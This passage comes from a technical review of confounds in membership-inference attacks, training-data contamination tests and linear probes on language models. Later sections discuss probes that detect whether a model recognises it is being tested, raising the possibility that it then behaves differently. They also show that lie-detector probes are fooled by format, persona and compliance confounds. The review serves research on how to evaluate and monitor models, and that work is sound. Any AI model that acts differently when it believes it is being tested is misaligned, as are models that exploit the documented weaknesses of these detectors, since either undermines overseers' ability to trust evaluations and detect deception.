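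Matching explains only part of the collapse. Gomez trained two smaller models and used the similarity attack on the same matched data. Its AUC was 0.941 for the model trained on 4 million pairs, 0.625 for 40 million and 0.511 for 400 million. The attack can therefore detect membership when the training set is small enough. He also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the average difference in similarity between members and non-members shrinks at least in proportion to *T*/*N*, where *N* is the number of training pairs and *T* is the number of passes through them. Each pair has too little influence on the largest model for this attack to detect.

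For language models, Wang and colleagues took a copy of a model saved partway through training and compared texts it had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled data. On five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, the blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 and the published attacks had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513. None of the attacks was significantly above chance.

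However, attacks sometimes beat chance on matched data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies OLMo 2, a fully open model family, and matches members and non-members of its training data on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. A bag-of-words classifier averaged 0.50, but the best attack averaged 0.68. Most of that success came from purpose-built mathematics datasets, where the better attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 elsewhere.

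Shi and colleagues also built an unmatched version by choosing members at random. On mathematical web pages, this raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. A confound can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one, so it is risky to assume that an attack's score is the membership signal plus an increase from the confound.

Training can leave a detectable trace even when a membership test scores low. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training with new documents inserted. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. For documents inserted once, attacks that used only the trained model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5. Comparing that model with the original, which had seen the same data apart from the insertions,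 raised the AUC to 0.767. The comparison identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 13 pairs would give it an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data.

In their experiment, subtracting the original model's score from the new model's would have attributed the inserted papers' entire improvement to membership. Held-out arXiv papers also became more predictable, by 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. The inserted papers gained only 0.023 nats more than their held-out partners, and this difference separates the effect of membership from the effect of training on similar papers.

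Researchers can easily miss a mismatch if they check the wrong features. *FiMMIA* (2025) describes a check much like the metadata-only test, in which logistic regression or gradient boosting predicts membership from simple features. Most of the recent benchmarks it examined failed badly, but LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, mostly passed. Yet Das and colleagues had already identified 8.9% of LAION-MI's members at a 1% false positive rate. The non-member captions had gone through translation software, which removed unusual characters that remained in some of the members' captions. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) found another difference in LAION-MI, that the similarity between image and caption predicted membership with an AUC of 0.668. Matching members and non-members on that similarity reduced this AUC to 0.503 and that of the paper's own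 attack from 0.611 to 0.571.

### Braun's probe and nuisance features

Measuring a confound and subtracting it doesn't correct for a mismatch between two sets. *VidLeaks* (2026), which studies models that generate video, compares its attack with a blind classifier. For one model, the attack's AUC is 0.875 and the blind classifier's is 0.821. The difference of 0.054 is not a measure of what the attack learned from the model.

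In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested this kind of reasoning for probes, in response to an earlier membership probe. That probe had an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on a deliberately contaminated model, where the members and non-members came from the same benchmarks.

Braun's method compares a suspect set, such as a benchmark's questions, with a reference set the model has not seen. At each layer, he trains a probe to predict from the activations which set a text belongs to. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. He measures its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two sets, on held-out texts. The probe uses only activations from before the answer to each question appears, because later activations could reveal how well the model knows the answer, which contamination itself would change.

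The nuisance classifier is another ridge regression on four groups of features:

- the average of the text's token embeddings, before the model has processed them
- the frequencies of sequences of three to five characters
- six surface statistics, including length, the share of digits and average word length
- summaries of how well a separate model, which has not trained on the texts, predicts them

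The obvious statistic is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ minus the nuisance accuracy:

Δ_ℓ = accuracy of the probe at layer ℓ − accuracy of the nuisance classifier

If Δ is reliably above zero at some layer, the model seems to distinguish the suspect texts by more than their surface features.

### False alarms from a larger nuisance set

Braun tested this statistic on artificial activations with 12 layers of 96 dimensions. He generated 200 suspect items and 400 reference items that differed in a surface variable but contained no membership signal. A test at the 5% level should therefore report contamination in about 5% of runs. He then increased the number of nuisance dimensions:

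| | 96 dimensions | 400 dimensions | 1,200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance accuracy | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.570 |
| False alarms using the largest Δ of any layer | 0.030 | 0.530 | 0.988 |
| False alarms using the average Δ | 0.030 | 0.640 | 0.975 |
| False alarms using the probe's accuracy alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 1,200 nuisance dimensions, the test based on the largest Δ gave a false positive for contamination almost every time. The difference grew because the nuisance classifier had become less accurate, even though the probe had not changed.

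A linear classifier learns one weight per dimension, and every weight has some estimation error because the training set is finite. With more dimensions and the same number of examples, these errors add up and the classifier predicts less accurately, even if the features contain just as much information about the label.

A simpler classifier makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Suppose two groups of texts have averages that are *δ* standard deviations apart, and the classifier estimates the direction between them from *n* texts in each group. With *p* independent dimensions, its accuracy on new texts is about

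Φ(*δ*² / (2√(*δ*² + 2*p*/*n*)))

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and 2*p*/*n* comes from the errors in the estimated averages. With *δ* = 1 and unlimited data, the accuracy is 0.69 for any number of dimensions. With 200 texts per group, it is 0.64 for 96 dimensions, 0.59 for 400 and 0.56 for 1,200, close to what Braun measured. A probe on 96-dimensional activations that detects only the same surface difference also scores 0.64, so it appears to beat the largest nuisance set by 0.08. The classifier with 1,200 dimensions would need nearly 20,000 texts per group to come within 0.01 of the 0.69 limit.

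Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this error. Braun's test compares the observed Δ with its values after many random shuffles of the suspect and reference labels, but shuffling also removes the surface difference between the two groups. Both classifiers then score about 0.5 and Δ is close to zero, however many dimensions the nuisance set has. An observed Δ of 0.08 therefore looks highly significant.

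The error is likely to matter in practice because a table of character sequences can have many more columns than the activations have dimensions. An analyst who adds nuisance features to be cautious might make false alarms more likely. Conversely, if the nuisance classifier has far fewer dimensions than the probe, it can learn a shared confound more accurately, and the subtraction may hide a real membership signal.

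### Comparing layers instead

Braun's replacement depends on how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. He gives each layer a weight *w*_ℓ, with the weights adding up to zero. Any amount subtracted equally from all layers then cancels:

Σ *w*_ℓ (accuracy_ℓ − nuisance accuracy) = Σ *w*_ℓ accuracy_ℓ

For example, suppose the probe's accuracy is 0.60 at an early layer and 0.66 at a later one, with weights of −1 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.06 whether the nuisance accuracy is 0.65 or 0.57. In the simulation above, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 0.025 for all three sizes of the nuisance set.

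Subtracting the baseline changes what the test measures. The embedding layer contains only information about the words, so a sign that the model remembers a text should appear in later layers. But surface features such as length can also become easier or harder to read in later layers. When Braun made the surface difference 50% easier to read by the last layer, the false alarm rate rose to 0.717. In a more realistic simulation, where noise built up across the layers, the surface difference became harder to read and the test could no longer detect a real signal.

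He therefore added a placebo split, which divides part of the reference set into two groups. The model has seen none of these texts, so a probe that separates the groups can't be detecting membership. Braun sorts the texts by a surface feature and puts those from opposite ends into different groups. He tries several such splits and keeps the one whose groups are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the suspect and reference sets. Training the probe on this split at every layer shows how the accuracy changes with depth when only surface features differ. He subtracts these accuracies layer by layer:

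*T* = Σ *w*_ℓ (accuracy_ℓ − placebo accuracy_ℓ)

Shuffling the suspect and reference labels and refitting the probe gives the null distribution of *T*, the values expected if the two sets do not differ.

The placebo correction reduced the false alarm rate in the 50% case from 0.717 to 0.050. It worked only when the placebo groups were as large as the sets in the main comparison. With half as many texts, the rate was 0.217 instead of 0.067, because a probe trained on fewer texts is less accurate. This is the same estimation error as before, caused here by fewer examples instead of more dimensions. Braun therefore requires a reference set twice as large as the suspect set, with half for the comparison and half for the placebo.

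### The uncertainty of the correction

On real models, the method first uses the nuisance classifier to decide whether a comparison is worth making. For WikiMIA, nuisance accuracy was about 0.86, and Braun gave no verdict. In four comparisons between texts from the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, and held-out texts from the same sources, nuisance accuracy was between 0.490 and 0.521. The method found no contamination in any of the four.

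His most informative data come from a model that another team had contaminated on purpose. They had inserted a random part of the test questions for PIQA, the benchmark of physical common sense, into its training data. Braun compared the inserted questions with the others, using versions of the model that had seen the inserted ones 7 or 50 times. Nuisance accuracy was close to chance, between 0.508 and 0.515. He ran each comparison once on the question alone and once on the full record:

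| Copies in training | Text the probe read | Original *p* | Spread of correction ÷ spread of null | Revised *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |

The first result looked like a detection, with *p* = 0.0075, or 0.03 after multiplying by four to allow for the four tests. But 7 copies oddly gave a clearer signal than 50, and the result was not significant without the placebo correction.

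The original *p*-values were calculated as if the placebo correction were exact, but the correction depends on how the reference texts are split. Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds. The standard deviation of the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution for the uncorrected result.

To allow for this, he added random noise with the correction's standard deviation to the null distribution. A rough calculation shows the effect. A *p*-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the average of a normal distribution. The added noise makes the distribution wider by a factor of

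√(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65

The result is then only 1.47 standard deviations above the average, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. Braun's own calculation gave 0.0745.

The revised value is also uncertain. A standard deviation estimated from eight seeds has a standard error of about 27%, and a change of that size would move the *p*-value to roughly 0.04 or 0.11. The noise calculation also assumes that the correction and the null distribution are independent, but they share some reference texts. Braun regards results this close to the threshold as unresolved.

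The problem had not appeared in Braun's simulations because he split the reference texts by a feature closely tied to the artificial surface difference. With real text, the analyst must guess which feature matters. A poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary, so the result varies much more from one seed to the next. When Braun made the feature less informative in a simulation, the standard deviation of the correction rose about twentyfold.

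The PIQA comparison probably didn't need the correction. The other team had chosen the inserted questions at random, so shuffling the labels already gives the results to expect if the model memorized none of them. The correction added noise without removing any systematic bias. It is needed more when the sets differ, as in WikiMIA, but the surface difference there was so large that Braun wouldn't interpret even the corrected result.

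### Accuracy differences for other probes

Subtraction is just as unreliable for probes that are meant to detect truth, deception or correctness. Suppose a metadata-only classifier is right 80% of the time on balanced labels and a probe is right 85% of the time. The difference of 5 percentage points is consistent with very different probes:

- One probe detects the intended property with 85% accuracy in every source and at every length, without using either variable. All of its 35-point advantage over chance comes from the property.
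- Another probe detects only source and length, but uses an interaction that the metadata-only classifier missed. None of its advantage comes from the property.

The difference between the probe's accuracy and the baseline's therefore does not measure how much of the probe's performance is independent of nuisance variables, even with unlimited data. With limited data, the difference also depends on how well each classifier learned from its features, as Braun's simulation shows. Practitioners can still use it to see which of the two predicts better on a given dataset.

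Conditional gain, the improvement from adding the probe's score to a classifier that already has the metadata, measures the probe's contribution better than subtracting the baseline does. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a similar design for membership. It tests whether a classifier given both the text and membership signals separates two sets of texts better than one given only the text. A poorly fitted metadata-only classifier inflates the conditional gain too.

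A simple check is to add several hundred columns of random numbers to the metadata and refit the metadata-only classifier. These columns contain no information about the label, so any increase in the probe's apparent advantage comes from estimation error. Boosted trees may be less sensitive to this than a linear model because they can ignore useless columns, but they can still overfit.

The interval around the difference should also include the uncertainty that comes from training both classifiers, which resampling only the test examples leaves out. The analyst can resample whole groups of training examples, refit both the probe and the metadata-only classifier each time, and score them on examples outside the resample. If the method includes a random choice, such as a placebo split, the analyst should make that choice again each time.

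## Testing whether a classifier uses the nuisance variable

A high metadata-only score means that a probe could succeed by reading a nuisance variable, but the probe may not be doing so. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, illustrates the gap with two probes. Let *T* be the intended property and *N* the nuisance variable, each 0 or 1. One probe outputs *T* and the other outputs *T* plus a fraction of *N*, here a half:

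| *T* | *N* | Probe that outputs *T* | Probe that outputs *T* + 0.5*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both probes rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUC of 1, even if the dataset is perfectly balanced. They differ only in how they respond when *N* changes and *T* doesn't. To find out what a probe uses, the analyst needs examples in which the property and the nuisance variable don't change together.

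### Editing the nuisance variable alone

One way to get such examples is to edit texts so that only the nuisance variable changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* for classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used a language model to propose surface patterns, written as short programs, and kept ten that predicted a label on held-out data. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. They counted a pattern as used if removing it reliably lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 0.03.

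BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. Three patterns that led BERT to predict a contradiction had no clear effect on RoBERTa. The two models had the same training data, so a test of the data alone could not have revealed this difference. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when that combination was present.

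On two sets of film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 predictive word patterns that the team could test. GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to remove the patterns, but it had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so BERT could presumably still recognise that opinion from other words. The measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit, because GPT-4o removed several patterns at once when they occurred together. In a manual check of 100 rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

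Klein applied the same idea to linear probes on two language models. He trained 70 ordinary probes for each combination of property and nuisance variable, on data in which the two agreed 90% of the time. His measure of sensitivity is

average change in score when an edit flips only *N* ÷ average difference in score between the two classes

For the probe that outputs *T* + 0.5*N*, the sensitivity is 0.5. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, restricted to probes whose AUC was statistically within 0.01 of the best:

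| Intended property | Nuisance variable | Probes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Two probes can distinguish surgeons from nurses equally well while one responds more than four times as strongly to gender. For some restaurant probes, rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect.

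The correlation in the training data caused most of this reliance. When Klein trained the probes on data in which the property and the nuisance variable were unrelated, the average effect of an edit stayed within 0.08 of zero for gender, first-person wording and negation. It remained as high as 0.28 for some of the restaurant probes, partly because the model represents opinions of food and of service in similar directions. The probes trained on correlated data relied more on first-person wording than on negation, even though only negation is related to sentiment in ordinary product reviews, so an analyst can't rule out a nuisance variable just because it seems irrelevant to the property.

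The edits are the weak point of this method. Two language models checked each edit and accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits, so the accepted ones may be unrepresentative. Replacing "not good" with "bad" also makes an opinion slightly stronger, which should change a good sentiment probe's output.

### Crossing format with context

Some researchers use probes to find out whether a model recognises when a prompt is a test, since it might then behave differently than in ordinary use. They typically train the probe on benchmark questions and real user requests, which differ in much more than their purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* removes one of these differences, length, by histogram matching. Before matching, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113. The paper divides the range of question lengths into 30 bins and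 draws as many user requests from each bin as it has benchmark questions, which leaves 1,076 of each. A classifier that used only length would then do little better than chance.

Format still separated the two classes, because the questions came from three benchmarks with fixed layouts (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K), while the requests were free-form messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

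The remedy is a crossed design, which includes every combination of the property and the nuisance variable. A language model rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, which supplied ordinary requests in benchmark format. For tests in conversational form, the study used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations. The experimenter trained one probe in the standard way, on two of the four combinations, and another on all four:

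| Share classified as tests | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

When format and context disagree, the standard probe's classification nearly always matches the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formality. Some rewrites accidentally included an answer to the question, which partly hid the effect of format. Before the experimenter removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

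The success of the probe trained on all four combinations is harder to interpret because source still determines the label, as it does for many of the mouse scans. Every ordinary request came from ShareGPT, and every test prompt came from one of four other datasets. The probe could reach 100% by recognising MuTual, and it was evaluated on examples from the same datasets it was trained on. MuTual is also a doubtful stand-in for conversational tests. The first line of a dialogue looks like ordinary conversation, so the standard probe's 0% may not be a mistake. The study also covers only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

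Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test. Those prompts are harmful requests that a real user might send, so a model may be unable to distinguish them from real requests. Still, the study doesn't show that the probe recognises a kind of test it hasn't seen. Conversational prompts from a held-out benchmark would be more informative.

Regressing out the source can't replace the missing combinations of source and label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took each of three types of reasoning from a different benchmark. Their probe identified the type with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance after they regressed source, number of answer options and response length out of the activations. They concluded that the probe had detected only format. But because each type had its own source, the regression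 would also have removed any average effect of the reasoning.

Another approach is to keep the task the same and change only the words that frame it as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its probe this way, from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. This matching rules out many confounds, but the probe may still depend on the particular framing. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, always around identical task text, which gave 36 probes per model. Two probes with the same framing but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while the similarity between probes with different framings was only 0.37.

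The choice of framing could reverse a study's conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, probe scores rose with model size under 21 of the 36 framings and fell under the other 15, with correlations from −0.99 to 0.94. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

He also examined the 400 prompts on which researchers usually score these probes. The words in the prompts predicted the label with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated that a prompt was a test. An analyst who checked only length would have missed this almost perfect confound.

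### Shuffling the evidence

Swapping parts of the input between examples can also separate a property from a nuisance variable, and it needs no new text. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, used it to audit weakly labelled benchmarks, whose labels come from simple rules instead of human judgement. Each item has a question or claim, some evidence and a label. The audit reports two numbers. The metadata ratio is

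accuracy of the metadata-only classifier ÷ accuracy of the full system

and the shuffling effect is

accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with evidence from other items

To calculate the shuffling effect, Shao keeps each question and label in place and shuffles the evidence across items, usually eight times. If the system is just as accurate with the wrong evidence, its accuracy doesn't depend on the evidence.

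HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. On a synthetic version, the shuffling effect was zero, meaning that the system did equally well with evidence for a different question. The metadata ratio alone would have been misleading, because it was a moderate 0.643, which suggests that the system does much more than read metadata.

Shao also reports a ratio corrected for chance, where *c* is the share of the commonest label:

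(metadata-only accuracy − *c*) / (full accuracy − *c*)

For synthetic HotpotQA, this was 0.03. If the full system got every label right, for example, the metadata-only accuracy would be 0.643 and *c* about 0.63. The metadata would then be almost useless for predicting the labels, and the metadata-only test would detect no problem with the dataset. The system must have predicted the labels from something else that the shuffle left in place, such as the wording of the question.

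The metadata ratio is also a poor summary of the two accuracies. With balanced binary labels, it equals 1 if both accuracies are 0.5 and if both are 0.8:

| Metadata-only accuracy | Full accuracy | Ratio | Ratio corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0/0, undefined |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

When both accuracies are 0.5, neither classifier has learned anything, perhaps because the task is too hard. When both are 0.8, the metadata predict most of the labels and could explain the full system's whole score. Correcting the ratio for chance distinguishes these cases, but the corrected ratio is unstable when the full system is barely better than guessing. For example, a metadata-only accuracy of 0.505 and a full-system accuracy of 0.51 give a corrected ratio of 0.5, but an error of half a percentage point in the metadata-only accuracy could change it to 0 or 1. Reporting both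 accuracies and the share of the most common label is clearer.

A weakness of the shuffling effect is that it depends on the classifier. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs much like MNLI, four models stronger than logistic regression had effects between 0.256 and 0.367. Logistic regression on the words had an effect of −0.010, which on its own would suggest that the labels don't depend on the first sentence. The regression probably failed because contradiction depends on how the two sentences interact. An effect near zero is therefore a reason to repeat the test with a better classifier.

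A large effect also needs careful interpretation. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, the stronger models had effects of 0.63 to 0.68. With shuffled evidence, one of them declined to give a verdict on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, which is sensible when the passage is about something else. The effect shows that the model can detect whether the evidence belongs to the claim, but not how well it reasons about that evidence.

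Shao found no natural benchmark that combined a moderate ratio with a convincing lack of dependence on the evidence. A version of HotpotQA rebuilt from real data had a shuffling effect of at most 0.002 with three of the stronger models, but 578 of its 600 test items had the same label, so the evidence could add little. Shao's purpose-built synthetic case shows that the combination is possible, but not that it is common.

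### Separating truth from likelihood and compliance

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, researchers asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once with a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) for a helpful assistant and once with a prompt for a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant's answers were true and the persona's were false, so a probe could get every label right by detecting which system prompt was used.

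To prevent this, the team kept the answers but placed both the true and false ones after the persona prompt. As a check, they also placed both after the assistant prompt. The prompt is the same for true and false answers in each arrangement. The true answer is usually more likely and fits the model's instructions after the assistant prompt, but the reverse holds after the persona prompt, where the false answer is usually more likely and fits the instructions. A probe that detects truth should score well in both arrangements.

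These are the AUCs of six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the assistant prompt | Both after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.328 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.819 |
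| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.986 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.976 | 0.885 |
| Simple facts plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.976 |

The "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect with the assistant prompt, but with the persona prompt it ranked most of the same true answers below the false ones.

To find out what the probes were following, the team built three further datasets, each of which reverses one association:

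- **Likelihood.** The model sees a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. The wrong answer to the next question is then the more likely one in all 100 pairs.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance.** The model must answer in a certain format, and only the wrong answer does so. If the instructions require square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

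Compliance was the most damaging. On Llama, eight of the nine existing probes had AUCs below 0.4, so they tended to classify obedient answers as true. The ninth had an AUC of 0.956, but only 0.196 on the original answers.

That exception illustrates a danger that Klein points out. If the property and the nuisance variable disagree in every test example, a probe that predicts the opposite of the nuisance variable gets a perfect score. The last probe in the table, which the team designed, needs checking for this. Its training data include forced-opposite questions, which instruct the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer always violates the instruction. A probe could learn from them that answers violating the instruction are true, and would then score 1.000 on the compliance test, as this one did. The assistant-prompt column is reassuring, because the true answers there follow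 the instruction and the AUC is still 0.978.

The forced-opposite questions seem to explain the improvement. A probe trained on otherwise similar facts without these questions scored 0.105 on the compliance test. The new probe's training data also includes an extra topic, chemical symbols, but dropping it made almost no difference.

The three tests don't cover every confound. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUC of at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so its scores must have depended on something that nobody has identified.

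### Which of two correlated features a probe follows

Experiments posted on an online forum in 2026 suggest that researchers can predict which of two perfectly correlated features a probe will follow. The researcher trained probes on passages in which two features were either both present or both absent, such as Spanish text containing code and English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English text containing code. The study used the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 37 features, which gave 663 usable pairs.

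A simple calculation explains what a linear probe should do. Suppose a passage's average activation is a fixed baseline plus *u* if the text is Spanish or minus *u* if it is English, and plus *v* if it contains code or minus *v* if it doesn't. The training classes then differ along the direction *u* + *v*, and a simple probe uses that direction. Relative to the baseline, its score for Spanish prose is

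(*u* − *v*) · (*u* + *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|²

If this is positive, the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, so it has learned to detect language; if it is negative, the probe has learned to detect code. The probe therefore detects whichever feature changes the activations more, regardless of which one the researcher intended.

The experiments fit this account well. The researcher gave each feature a single number for its strength, like a chess rating, and used the difference between two features' strengths to predict which one the probe would follow. The predictions were right for 96.5% of the pairs left out of the fit. A feature's strength closely matched the size of its effect on the activations, and the ranking of the features was nearly the same in four other models.

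The features that matter most for safety, such as lying, sycophancy and harmful advice, were among the weakest. Language and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest. Making the weaker feature more extreme, even to the point where every sentence in a passage was an outrageous lie, changed the winner in only one of the 663 pairs. So if the false passages in a training set also have a different tone, a linear probe will probably learn the tone.

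These results come from passages that a language model wrote on request, and AI agents ran most of the experiments. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong, but was fairly confident in the overall pattern.

If a probe relies on large features because of their size, rescaling the activations might change which feature it uses. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests whitening, which gives every direction in the activations the same variance before the probe is fitted. The paper argues that, under certain assumptions, the probe then relies mainly on the intended feature. The benefit was weaker on MultiNLI (also called MNLI), where the lowest accuracy for any group stayed about the same. Whitening reduces the advantage of large features, but the intended feature isn't always the smaller one.

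Adding examples in which the features disagree is more direct. In the forum experiments, the effect depended on the number of such examples, not their share of the training set. Adding only one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, let the classifier handle the other in 69% of cases. This usually failed when one feature was much stronger, and most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. For those features, a researcher should collect examples of all four combinations.
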